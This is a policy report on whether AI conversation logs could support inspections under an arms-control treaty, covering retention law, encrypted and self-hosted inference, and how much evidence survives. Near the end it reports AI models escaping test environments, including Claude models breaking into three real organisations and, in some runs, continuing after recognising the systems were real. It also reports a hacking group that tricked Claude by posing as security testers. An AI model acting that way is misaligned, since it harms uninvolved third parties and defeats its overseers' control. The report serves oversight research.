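A legal hold is an order or duty to stop deleting records because a legal proceeding may need them. It can preserve records still waiting to be erased, but it cannot recover those already gone. If deleted chats are kept for 30 days before being erased, a hold that began on 13 May 2025 could preserve chats deleted since about mid-April. This is probably why OpenAI describes the data it still holds as dating from April to September 2025. Saved conversations can go back much further because OpenAI had no schedule for deleting them.

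Logs can therefore be lost before a court orders a company to keep them. More than sixteen months passed between the Times's lawsuit and the May 2025 order. American companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence as soon as they expect a lawsuit, but OpenAI and the publishers disagreed about what this duty required for ordinary users' chats. The publishers say OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs during the dispute and has told them the deletions cannot be reversed.

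Records that are kept can still be hard to use. The News Plaintiffs' motion describes searchable tables covering 30 days, after which OpenAI deletes the data or compresses it for long-term storage. An OpenAI engineer said in 2025 that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for particular text, a claim the publishers dispute. OpenAI also told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. An inspector might therefore need help from the provider's engineers even after getting every file.

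A legal hold cannot preserve text that a provider never stored, so the order did not affect OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) customers. OpenAI did store ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, but the court exempted them and left them under each customer's control.

US investigators can act faster than the publishers did, because the Stored Communications Act lets them require a communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, without first going to court. These requests do not cover future records, and investigators still need legal authority to read what the provider has saved. A treaty could give inspectors a similar power, requiring a provider to preserve a suspect's records on the day it receives the request.

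The size of a sample also limits what anyone can find in it. Twenty million chats are enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles. But if the full set contained at least 10 billion chats, any one conversation had at most a 1 in 500 chance of being selected. A weapons project with 50 saved conversations would have had at most about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the sample at all.

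If a company loses evidence it should have preserved, an American court can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company, but only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. A treaty could allow a similar assumption about unexplained gaps in a suspect's log. It would need to require less than proof of intent, since an inspector is unlikely to learn why a foreign government's contractor deleted a file.

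### The EU Court of Justice and records about everyone

The main limits on laws that require everyone's logs to be kept come from court cases about phone and internet companies. In 2006 the EU adopted a directive that made these companies keep data about everyone's communications for six months to two years. The data showed who had contacted whom, when, how and from where, but not what they had said.

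The Court of Justice struck down the EU's Data Retention Directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but the directive covered practically the whole population, including people with no link to crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. It also allowed the same long retention periods for all data, regardless of how useful the data was.

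Several countries kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) the Court ruled that these too could not require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime. They could still require companies to keep data about selected people or places if objective evidence linked those people or places to serious crime.

Governments replied that this would leave them unable to prevent terrorist attacks. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the Court allowed some exceptions, including general retention during a serious threat to national security. It also allowed urgent orders to freeze existing data, much like a legal hold. In *SpaceNet* (2022) it rejected a German law that required most data to be kept for ten weeks and location data for four, because even data kept for such short periods could reveal a great deal about a person's life.

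In a second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment (2024), the Court gave governments more freedom to require data retention. The case concerned a French agency that identifies people who share copyrighted films and music online. The Court accepted that a law may require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, even to fight minor crime. But the companies must keep the addresses separate from other data, so that nobody can combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life.

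Together the cases produce the following test.

| What a law may make companies keep | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable; a limited period, which the government may renew; review by a court or independent body |
| Traffic and location data about selected people or places | Serious crime or a threat to public security; objective reasons for the selection; a period no longer than strictly necessary |
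| Everyone's IP addresses | Serious crime; or any crime, with strict separation from other data |
| Everyone's names and contact details | Any crime |
| Existing data relevant to an investigation | Serious crime or national security; an order that a court can review |

The European Commission has been preparing a new law on data retention. It promised to assess the options in its June 2025 plan for police access to data, and it consulted the public that summer. Many governments wanted the law to cover messaging apps as well as telecoms companies. In December 2025 the German justice ministry proposed a narrower national rule that would require internet companies to keep IP addresses for three months. A retention law for communications services would not automatically cover chatbots, so EU legislators would have to add them if they wanted AI logs kept.

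### A treaty duty to keep AI conversations

Suppose the treaty organisation in Vienna persuaded the EU to pass a law making AI providers keep every conversation for two years. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Court relied on directly in *Digital Rights Ireland*, would bind the legislators who wrote that law. Most of the Court's later cases rest on an EU directive about electronic communications, which may not apply to a chatbot because a chatbot generally does not carry messages between people.

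The law would almost certainly fail. It would cover hundreds of millions of people with no link to weapons, which was the central fault in the 2006 directive. It would also cover the text of their conversations. In *Schrems* (2015), on transfers of Facebook data to the United States, the Court said that giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. No public interest can justify such a violation. The EU could reply that providers would hold the text and inspectors would open only a few conversations, but it would still have to show that keeping all of them was strictly necessary.

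National security is a stronger argument, since a biological attack could kill a great many people. However, the Court's exception requires a government to show that the threat is genuine and at least foreseeable, and it applies only for a limited period. A permanent treaty duty has no such limit. Regular renewals with judicial review might solve that problem, but the Court has allowed general retention only of traffic and location data, not of content.

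A duty covering only metadata would have a better chance. Names and IP addresses fit the exceptions best, and providers already keep invoices for tax purposes, usually for years. Detailed records of everyone's requests are riskier. If somebody sends messages at three in the morning through an app for people with depression, the app's name and the times alone reveal something private. Classifier results are riskier still because they disclose a conversation's subject. A law could reduce the risk by requiring account names, request times and classifier results to be stored separately, and by letting an inspector connect them only for a particular suspect.

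Legislators could also require full conversations to be kept only for the most capable models. The Court has not ruled out selection criteria other than people and places, and they could argue that these models create a particular danger. That argument is strongest for a model like Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. Each partner could learn about the logging before applying and accept it, as buyers of dangerous chemicals accept checks. The argument is much weaker for a model available to the general public, because a duty to log every user would again cover mostly innocent people.

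Before the EU concludes an international agreement, a member state, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice, without waiting for a lawsuit, whether the agreement is compatible with EU law. The Parliament did this with an agreement to send airline passenger data to Canada.

### Records from banks and airlines

Governments already make companies in finance and air travel keep or share records about very large numbers of innocent customers. The table compares three such systems.

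| | Money-laundering rules in the EU | Airline passenger data in the EU | EU–US agreement on bank transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Identity checks and transactions | Names, routes, payment details and other booking data | Messages about international transfers |
| Holder | The bank | A unit of the national authorities | The US Treasury |
| Period | Five years after the customer leaves, with possible extensions of up to five more | Six months for everyone; up to five years for passengers whom objective evidence links to a threat | Up to five years for data that no search has extracted |
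| Access | A national financial intelligence unit can ask the bank | Automated checks before travel; later access needs approval from a court or independent body | Searches need existing information linking the subject to terrorism |

Under the money-laundering rules, a bank keeps the records and reports suspicious transactions to the financial intelligence unit, but it must not warn the customer. By contrast, under some of their new arrangements, Anthropic sends its Safety Cases to the customer, and OpenAI gives written notice before it begins Safety Retention. A law on AI misuse could forbid such warnings when the customer is the suspect but allow them when somebody has stolen the customer's credentials.

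The main practical criticism is that banks report too much, partly to protect themselves from fines. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that only about a tenth of suspicious transaction reports led to further investigation. The Court of Justice also limited who may see financial records in 2022, when it struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to the general public.

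The Court was stricter with airline data in *Opinion 1/15* (2017), ruling that the EU could not conclude its proposed agreement with Canada as written. The Court accepted that Canada could receive data about all air passengers and check it automatically before they arrived. But once passengers had left, Canada could keep their data only if objective evidence suggested they might pose a risk of terrorism or serious crime. Canada would also need approval from a court or independent body before most later uses. The EU and Canada signed a revised agreement in 2024.

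The EU's own passenger data directive allowed governments to keep everybody's data for five years. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the Court let the directive stand but interpreted it narrowly. Under that reading, governments may keep ordinary passengers' data for only six months and may use the data only against terrorism and serious crimes connected with air travel. A government may include all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat.

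This compromise would suit AI logs better than a uniform two-year period. A provider could keep data for a few months and then delete everything except records connected to a suspect. But passenger data does not include the text of private conversations, so the Court might require a much shorter period for chats.

In its 2022 judgment, the Court noted that at least five out of six passengers the system flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false alarms, and it required a person to check each match. It also ruled out self-learning AI that could change its own criteria without human review, partly because it might be impossible to explain why the system had flagged a particular passenger. A provider's classifier may stay fixed between updates, but its decisions can be just as hard to explain. A law that sent flagged chats straight to inspectors would therefore be vulnerable in court.

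The agreement on bank transfers is the nearest precedent for international inspection. Since 2010 it has given the US Treasury data from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. Europol must first check that each American request is necessary and as narrow as possible. Treasury analysts may search the data only for people or organisations they already have reason to connect with terrorism, and they may not look through it for unusual patterns.

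Independent overseers work at the Treasury, including one appointed by the European Commission. They can examine every search as it happens, ask for more justification and block the search. An AI treaty could use this arrangement without sending the logs abroad. An inspector would go to the provider in Dublin with evidence about a particular account, and an overseer appointed by another government would approve or stop the search. The evidence would have to come from somewhere else, such as an intelligence report or a safety signal.

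Critics object that SWIFT hands over data about large numbers of people so that the Treasury can search for a few. Europol checks the American requests, but in 2011 its data protection supervisors found that the requests were too vague to assess properly and that Europol had approved them anyway. Europol's staff had received some of the justification only orally, so the supervisors had no written record of it to examine. In 2013, after reports that American intelligence had secretly tapped SWIFT, the European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission kept it in force.

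## Encrypted, on-device and self-hosted inference

A law that makes providers keep conversations helps an inspector only if the providers can read them. Apple, Google and Meta now run some AI features on machines that are meant to hide users' requests from the company operating the machines. Some people also run models on their own phones, laptops or servers, where no provider sees what they ask.

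### From the phone to the model and back

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to a data centre, but the server has to decrypt it before a model can process it, and the company running the server can then copy it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading its memory. If a model runs inside a TEE, the company's staff should not be able to see the prompt even while the model is processing it.

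WhatsApp uses TEEs to summarise messages and suggest wording. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, describes what happens when a user asks for a summary of a group chat:

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without showing which one.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay removes the phone's network address, so Meta's system assigns a machine without knowing who is asking.
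3. The machine returns an attestation, which contains fingerprints of the software it has loaded. The processor signs the attestation with a key unique to that chip.
4. The phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD, which made the chip, and that the fingerprints appear in a log kept by Cloudflare, another outside company. If a check fails, the phone sends no messages.
5. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only the phone and the TEE have. The model processes them inside the TEE and returns an encrypted summary.
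6. When the session ends, the TEE keeps nothing. Its software has no database, so the phone has to send the whole conversation again if the user asks a follow-up question.

The only full record left is on the user's phone. WhatsApp users can turn on a report of their requests, the answers and the attestations, but it is off by default. Apple offers a similar report for its own service. An inspector with access to a suspect's phone could read these reports, but a careful suspect would never turn them on.

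Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system announced in 2024 that follows almost the same steps on servers that use Apple's own chips. The user's device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, so an attacker who broke into one server could read only a small share of the traffic. Each server also generates new disk encryption keys whenever it restarts, which makes any data left on the disk unreadable.

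In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of this work would move to Google's data centres, on processors from Intel and NVIDIA. Apple still controls the software, and Google is not supposed to be able to read the requests processed there, so it should have no readable copies to give an inspector.

TEEs add little to the computing time needed to run a model. *OpenPcc* (2026) tested a system built from ordinary Intel and NVIDIA hardware with Llama 3 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. The system's extra steps added less than 10 per cent to the model's computing time, not counting the overhead of the TEE hardware.

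Other providers may therefore follow. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, put the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such a system by mid-2027 at about 70 per cent. It quotes OpenAI's statement, made during the dispute over the 20 million chats, that its long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI cannot read them. Saved ChatGPT conversations are now among the best sources for an inspector, and this change would remove that source for new conversations.

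### What each operator can see and hand over

Companies that do not want to design their own system can use OpenPCC, an open standard from the startup Confident Security. It is a different project from the one in the *OpenPcc* paper. Mortensen (2025) argues in *Introducing OpenPCC* that the only way to guarantee that nobody can subpoena prompts is not to store them. Mortensen's company sells a hosted version, so this is partly a sales pitch, but OpenAI's experience in court supports the argument.

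The table compares the four systems using Apple's and Meta's documents, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) and OpenPCC's project page.

| System | What can leave the protected machines, apart from the answer | Who can examine the software | What the operator could probably produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Approved logs and measurements, such as a request's approximate size, the feature used and the time taken | Anyone, from published program files and some source code | Those measurements, without a link to an account |
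| Google Private AI Compute | Anonymous statistics; other data stays inside by default | Auditors chosen by Google; the public gets only fingerprints of the programs | Anonymous statistics |
| Meta Private Processing | Approved log lines, counters, machine-load figures and web-search queries | Eligible researchers, who get the programs but not the models or system instructions | Those logs, and any search queries it has kept, without users' names |
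| OpenPCC | No prompts, answers or identities, if the operator follows the standard | Anyone, because the code is open source | Depends on the operator, but no text or identities by design |

The outside checks vary widely in quality. Apple promises to publish every production version of its software within 90 days of recording it in a public log. Google hired the security firm NCC Group, whose *Public Report* (2025) covers the system's architecture and selected components. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC Group found a way to use timing to unmask some users under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations but had not yet done so.

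Meta's system has drawn the most public criticism, partly because Meta let auditors publish detailed findings. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed most of them before launch, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*.

TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log that phones rely on in step 4. Thirty were still at their first entry and ten had never been set up. This raised doubts about whether the outside check was working at the time, though it did not show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

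Apple's *Legal Process Guidelines*, written for services such as iCloud, say that Apple can provide only data it still holds. An inspector would learn almost nothing about a suspect from the data Apple holds for Private Cloud Compute.

Some traces remain outside the TEEs. When Meta's model needs current information, it sends a web-search query in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Each prompt can produce up to five queries of up to 100 characters each. An inspector might learn from a stored query that somebody had asked about a particular toxin, but not who. Google uses a separate server to check that a device is genuine before issuing it an anonymous token. If that server keeps records, Google could perhaps show that a suspect's phone had used the service.

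A court might instead order a company to change its software to keep the text. Apple or Meta could do this technically, but the new version would have to appear in the public log before users' devices would accept it. Researchers could then examine it, so a secret order would probably not stay secret for long, although Apple's 90-day limit might delay discovery. Targeting one suspect would also be difficult. The machines cannot identify the user, so the new software would have to record everybody's text or search it for clues to who wrote it. In the EU, an order to record everybody would conflict with the limits that the Court of Justice set for phone records.

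### What an attestation proves

An attestation can prove that a genuine processor had loaded a particular version of a piece of software, which is useful for checking compliance with rules about software. If a treaty required every public chatbot to run an approved filter, an inspector could compare the fingerprint in the attestation with the approved filter's fingerprint. Meta logs the thresholds for what it calls integrity checks as a separate item, so outsiders could see that a threshold had changed.

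But the attestation is the same whether the user asked for a cake recipe or for instructions to make a nerve agent. It also does not show who asked or how many requests the machine handled, and an operator could run other machines that never produce attestations.

Even the evidence about software is incomplete, because Meta publishes fingerprints of its models but not the models themselves. An inspector could use the fingerprints to confirm that the same model ran in March and April, but not to learn what the model could do.

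A fingerprint also identifies the compiled program, which is hard for people to read, rather than its source code. To match the two, outsiders need a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same program. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds at the end of 2025. Trail of Bits treated this as a serious problem at Meta, because changing a single instruction could create a backdoor. *OpenPcc* found in June 2026 that outsiders still could not rebuild Apple's software.

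Users also have to trust whoever certifies the hardware. In Apple's original design, they rely on Apple to make the chip, certify it and run the service. The version in Google's data centres requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components. Even with this evidence, which may be enough for an iPhone owner, a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would still depend on keys controlled by American companies.

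### A safety classifier inside the TEE

A provider that cannot read prompts can still filter them, because a classifier can run in the same protected environment as the model. The main program sends the prompt or draft answer to the classifier, then delivers the answer or refuses, depending on the result. Meta uses classifiers this way and also hides the amount of data that passes between them and the main program, because a change in that amount could reveal the result.

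Incognito Chat lets WhatsApp users talk to Meta's chatbot without Meta being able to read the conversation. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, says the chatbot steers users away from harmful topics, then refuses, and eventually stops responding (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*).

This may prevent some misuse, but it leaves no evidence. If the chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb, neither Meta nor an inspector learns that somebody asked. The TEE also treats each request independently, so the classifier, like the single-request checks under ZDR, misses misuse that is visible only across several requests.

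Developers could write the software to let some information out. Tetali, of OpenAI, argues that TEEs can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already produces alerts without text. OpenAI has also said that in its planned encrypted system, a small team of reviewers might still see cases of serious misuse, such as threats to somebody's life.

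*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cautions that a company that can release messages meeting certain criteria can later widen those criteria. The essay proposes that companies publish verifiable figures on how often they use such exceptions. An attested program would help because researchers could see when the criteria changed, provided the company let them read the criteria.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

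Trusted execution environments (TEEs) mainly protect against attacks through software. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's protections using fairly cheap equipment. The chipmakers say TEEs were never meant to stop every attack. AMD excludes some attacks on memory from the threats it promises to resist, and NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

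The companies that run the services rely on other defences. Apple takes detailed images of its servers' components during manufacture, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers arrive. Meta relies on guarded data centres and anonymous routing, which stops an attacker from steering a chosen person's messages to a compromised machine. Trail of Bits also found that an attacker who had extracted a key once could have kept using an old attestation. Meta fixed this by making each attestation include a fresh random number from the user's phone.

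These defences depend on the operator wanting to keep attackers out, but under a treaty the operator could be the attacker. A government that ran its own data centre could take a server apart at leisure, and if it extracted the signing key, it could forge attestations for software that was not running. Inspectors would therefore need some control over the hardware, for example by sealing it, before they could rely on its attestations.

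### Homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the hardware, because the server computes on the data without decrypting it. For example, a user could encrypt 3 and 5 and send them to a server. The server would add the two encrypted values and return an encrypted result, which the user would decrypt to get 8, with all three numbers hidden from the server throughout.

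A language model's computation is mostly addition and multiplication, so in principle a server can run a whole model this way. Software approximates the other operations. Each operation adds a little random error, called noise, to the encrypted values, so the server has to run a slow cleaning step called bootstrapping before the noise overwhelms the data.

Language models generate text one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. In most encrypted systems, the user's computer has to decrypt each result, choose the next token and send it back. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that runs this whole loop on the server, so the user can go offline until the answer is ready. Caching earlier results reduced the number of bootstraps, the operations that refresh encrypted data so that computation can continue,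 from 11,751 to 1,072 per token.

The table shows three recent measurements, the other two from *Cachemir* (2026) and *ROSETTA* (2026).

| Work | Model | Time to generate one token |
|---|---|---|
| *Cachemir*, February 2026 | Llama 3 8B | 1.6 minutes on a GPU |
| *ROSETTA*, September 2026 | Three models, up to Llama 3 8B | 1.3 to 6.8 minutes on a GPU |
| Kanpak and Unat, October 2026 | GPT-2 small | 9.1 minutes on one NVIDIA H100 |

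Without encryption, a single data-centre GPU can run Llama 3 8B at roughly 100 tokens a second for one user. At *Cachemir*'s speed, encryption makes the model about 10,000 times slower, so an answer of 500 tokens, or a few paragraphs, would take more than 13 hours. Kanpak and Unat's system would take over three days to produce an answer of the same length, and it runs a model released in 2019 that is far too weak for most work.

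Adding hardware does not easily solve this. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system ran more slowly on eight consumer GPUs than on four because the links between them were too slow. There has been progress, though. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a system that passed a 128-token input through all 32 layers of the model on a single H100.

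At these speeds, nobody can run a useful chatbot or coding agent under homomorphic encryption, let alone one of the largest models. An inspector investigating events in 2026 can almost entirely ignore the possibility that someone did. The technique is more practical for small tasks, such as looking up an item in a database without revealing which one.

If homomorphic encryption became fast enough for large models, it would be worse for inspectors than trusted execution environments (TEEs). A provider could run a classifier on the encrypted text, but the result would also be encrypted, and only the user could read it. The account, time and size of the request could remain visible, because the encryption covers only the content.

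### Phones, laptops and company servers

People who run a model on their own hardware need none of this cryptography. Apple runs many features entirely on the device, such as deciding which notifications are urgent. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and use it offline.

Memory is the main limit. Developers often compress models to 4 bits per parameter, so a billion parameters take up half a gigabyte. The table's rough figures assume this compression. The model also needs some memory for the conversation.

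| Parameters | Memory for the model | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2 GB | A recent phone |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory or a good gaming PC |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with several data-centre GPUs |

Llama 3 8B takes more than a minute per token under homomorphic encryption but runs comfortably on a laptop without it. The strongest open-weight models still need a server, which a company or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent. Most individuals would have to use a weaker model.

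The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse, but The Next Web reported that the model still scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, up from 33 per cent for its predecessor. Someone planning a cyberattack can therefore avoid providers' logs by running an open-weight model themselves, and the model they use need only be some months behind the best closed ones.

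On a laptop, the evidence is the traces that Staeves and colleagues catalogue, such as chat histories and caches. The user can delete these traces or avoid creating them, and an inspector first has to know which laptop to examine.

A company server usually offers more evidence. There may be request logs, sign-in records and backups, and employees who remember what the system was for. If the company rents the machines, the cloud provider's bills show how many GPUs the company used and for how long. Once it starts, the EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems will apply wherever the model runs. But if a company installs OpenPCC on its own servers, even its administrators may be unable to read what employees ask.

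### Closed government networks

Governments run models on networks that are cut off from the internet or restricted to people with security clearance. The model may come from a commercial developer, but the requests never reach the developer's ordinary monitoring systems.

A developer may know little about how its model is used in war. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven, the software company Palantir's targeting system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In June, The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

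The Pentagon or Palantir may still have detailed records of what the system did that morning, which Amodei's statement does not rule out. But an inspector could not get those records from Anthropic and would need the cooperation of the government whose conduct was in question.

This is probably the most serious gap in the evidence for verifying a treaty between states. The weapons research or cyber operations that such a treaty would forbid are the kind of work governments do on closed networks. Commercial retention policies don't apply there, and a government is unlikely to let foreign inspectors read its classified requests.

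### Whether retention rules drive customers away

A rule that makes providers keep more text could push some customers towards models that leave no text with any provider. The limited evidence so far suggests this, but much of it comes from people with a commercial interest.

The best evidence concerns specific decisions, such as the ARC Prize Foundation's refusal to test Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays a September 2026 report by The Information, describes companies that limited which models their employees could use and for which tasks. However, a company that restricts Fable may switch to an older version of Claude or to an OpenAI model, and either can still leave records with a provider.

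The evidence for a wider move to self-hosting is weaker. *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports growing interest in "sovereign AI", which for a company means controlling its own models and machines. An unnamed adviser to businesses told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's rule. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir also warned companies against relying on the leading AI developers, but their own companies compete with those developers for the same budgets. None of these statements includes a count of customers who moved to open models.

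Many customers also fear that the developers will learn from their data and build competing products, although OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train on business customers' data. These customers might leave even if every provider offered ZDR. Others will stay because self-hosting is expensive and needs expert staff. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at the security firm Optiv, told Forlini that companies are "trading control for responsibility".

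A regulator considering a retention rule should still allow for some customers leaving their providers. Suppose 100 business customers have ZDR, a new rule requires providers to keep 30 days of their text, and 20 of them move to their own servers. The inspector gains a month of text from 80 customers but loses the account records and classifier results that providers held on the other 20. If the customers with something to hide are the most likely to leave, the rule could make the worst cases harder to find.

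Anthropic could help measure the effect. It knows which customers with ZDR never turned on retention for Fable 5, and whether their use of its older models fell after June. A sharp fall would suggest that they had taken their work elsewhere, though Anthropic would not know where.

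## How much evidence would survive until an inspection

Even a provider that stores every conversation may have deleted the relevant ones by the time an inspector asks for them. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much evidence would be left.

### A formula for the surviving share

Suppose somebody misuses a model for L days and then stops. D days later, a legal hold takes effect and the provider stops deleting records. Until then, it has deleted each record T days after making it. If the person used the model equally every day, the share of the records that still exists is:

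max(0, min(L, T − D)) / L

When the hold begins, the provider has records from the past T days. The misuse ended D days before the hold, so these records cover its last T − D days. The formula caps this number at L, the length of the misuse in days, and sets it to zero if D is greater than T.

The table assumes 20 days of misuse and a 30-day log.

| Days between the end of the misuse and the hold | Share of records left |
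|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 75% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 25% |
| 30 | 0% |

After the first ten days, the inspector loses 5 per cent of the evidence with each further day of delay. If the misuse is very short, a 30-day log would contain either all of it or none. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a user spent about an hour having Claude draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

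The formula covers only text that the provider stored and the inspector can read. Providers might store the text of 60 per cent of traffic, and an inspector might be able to read 80 per cent of that because customers hold the keys to the rest. Both figures are guesses for illustration. With them, if the hold comes 25 days after the misuse ended, the inspector can read 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 12 per cent of the evidence.

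The 12 per cent is an average over many cases. If a suspect used one account under one contract, the inspector would probably find either readable text from the last five days of the misuse (a 48 per cent chance, on the same assumptions) or nothing (52 per cent).

Storing all traffic would raise the average from 12 to 20 per cent, and making all stored text readable would raise it to 15 per cent. Doubling the retention period to 60 days would raise it to 48 per cent. Imposing the hold after 10 days instead of 25 would have the same effect without requiring the provider to keep innocent people's conversations any longer.

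### How long misuse goes unnoticed

Realistic values for D are hard to find, because a provider may say when it stopped an operation without saying when the operation began. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack on about 30 organisations by a group that Anthropic says is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the attack in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. It made the campaign public on 13 November (Fortune, 2025).

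If a government had first heard of the campaign from that announcement and demanded a hold at once, the demand would have come about seven weeks after the attackers' last activity, assuming that was in late September. An ordinary 30-day log would no longer have contained any of their activity. The text may well have survived still, because Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years. The formula therefore matters most for misuse that the provider has not noticed.

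Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) dates the report to 10 September, so the public learned of the earliest operations about nine months after Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic says it told the authorities about cases where appropriate, but those authorities might not have included an inspector from another country.

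In one of these operations, Chinese-speaking hackers targeted roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic does not say how long they were active, but their search for flaws in network equipment, one part of the operation, continued for at least a month. Another group used a stolen API key, the credential that a customer's software uses to reach the model, for about three weeks. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. If records are deleted after 30 days, the earliest records of a month-long operation start to disappear as soon as it ends.

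Victims of hacking often take longer to notice. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that, in investigations carried out in 2025 by Google's security business Mandiant, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Some intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days.

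Kutscher does not attribute these intrusions to AI, but the delays suggest when an investigator might start asking whether an intruder had used a model. The next table applies the formula to these delays, assuming that the hold comes a week after the victim notices. It covers two intruders, one who uses the model throughout and one who uses it only for the first 14 days, perhaps to find a way in.

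| Time until the victim notices | Model used throughout, 30-day log | Model used throughout, 90-day log | Model used for the first 14 days only, either log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 122 days | 19% | 68% | 0% |
| 400 days | 6% | 21% | 0% |

A 30-day log is therefore adequate for a typical intrusion but poor for espionage, which a treaty between states would be more likely to cover. Kutscher similarly complains that many organisations keep ordinary computer logs for 90 days, which is too short to show how a BRICKSTORM intruder first got in. A week is also an optimistic assumption for the hold, because two governments could take months to agree on an inspection.

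The surviving records are always the latest ones. In the 2025 campaign, the hackers began by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. An inspector with only the last few days of text might have found the data theft but not the deception that made it possible.

Less evidence may be lost when AI agents do the work. The hackers who targeted 50 organisations had their agents save target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions, so that each session could resume where the last one stopped. If the agents loaded these notes into their prompts, one day of prompts could summarise weeks of activity. The notes might also remain on the hackers' machines long after the provider deleted its log.

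### Incidents found in stored transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic found serious incidents by searching old transcripts, though these came from its own tests and not from customers. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 stored runs of its cybersecurity tests for similar events.

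By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In each incident, a Claude model had been told that its hacking exercise was a simulation without internet access. But the test machines were connected to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

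The earliest incidents dated from April, but if Anthropic had deleted test transcripts after 30 days, it would have had none from before 23 June. The victims could not have supplied the missing evidence, because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The text also helped to explain what had happened. In the four runs that affected one of the organisations, Claude's written reasoning showed that it eventually recognised the system as real and continued anyway. Billing data and timestamps could not have shown this. Anthropic was also able to discuss giving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to all the transcripts for an outside review.

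### What a random sample can and cannot show

Nobody can read a month of a large provider's text, so an inspector might read a random sample. Suppose one stored record in 10,000 shows a violation. The chance that n random records all show no violation is then 0.9999 to the power of n. For 30,000 records this is about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation.

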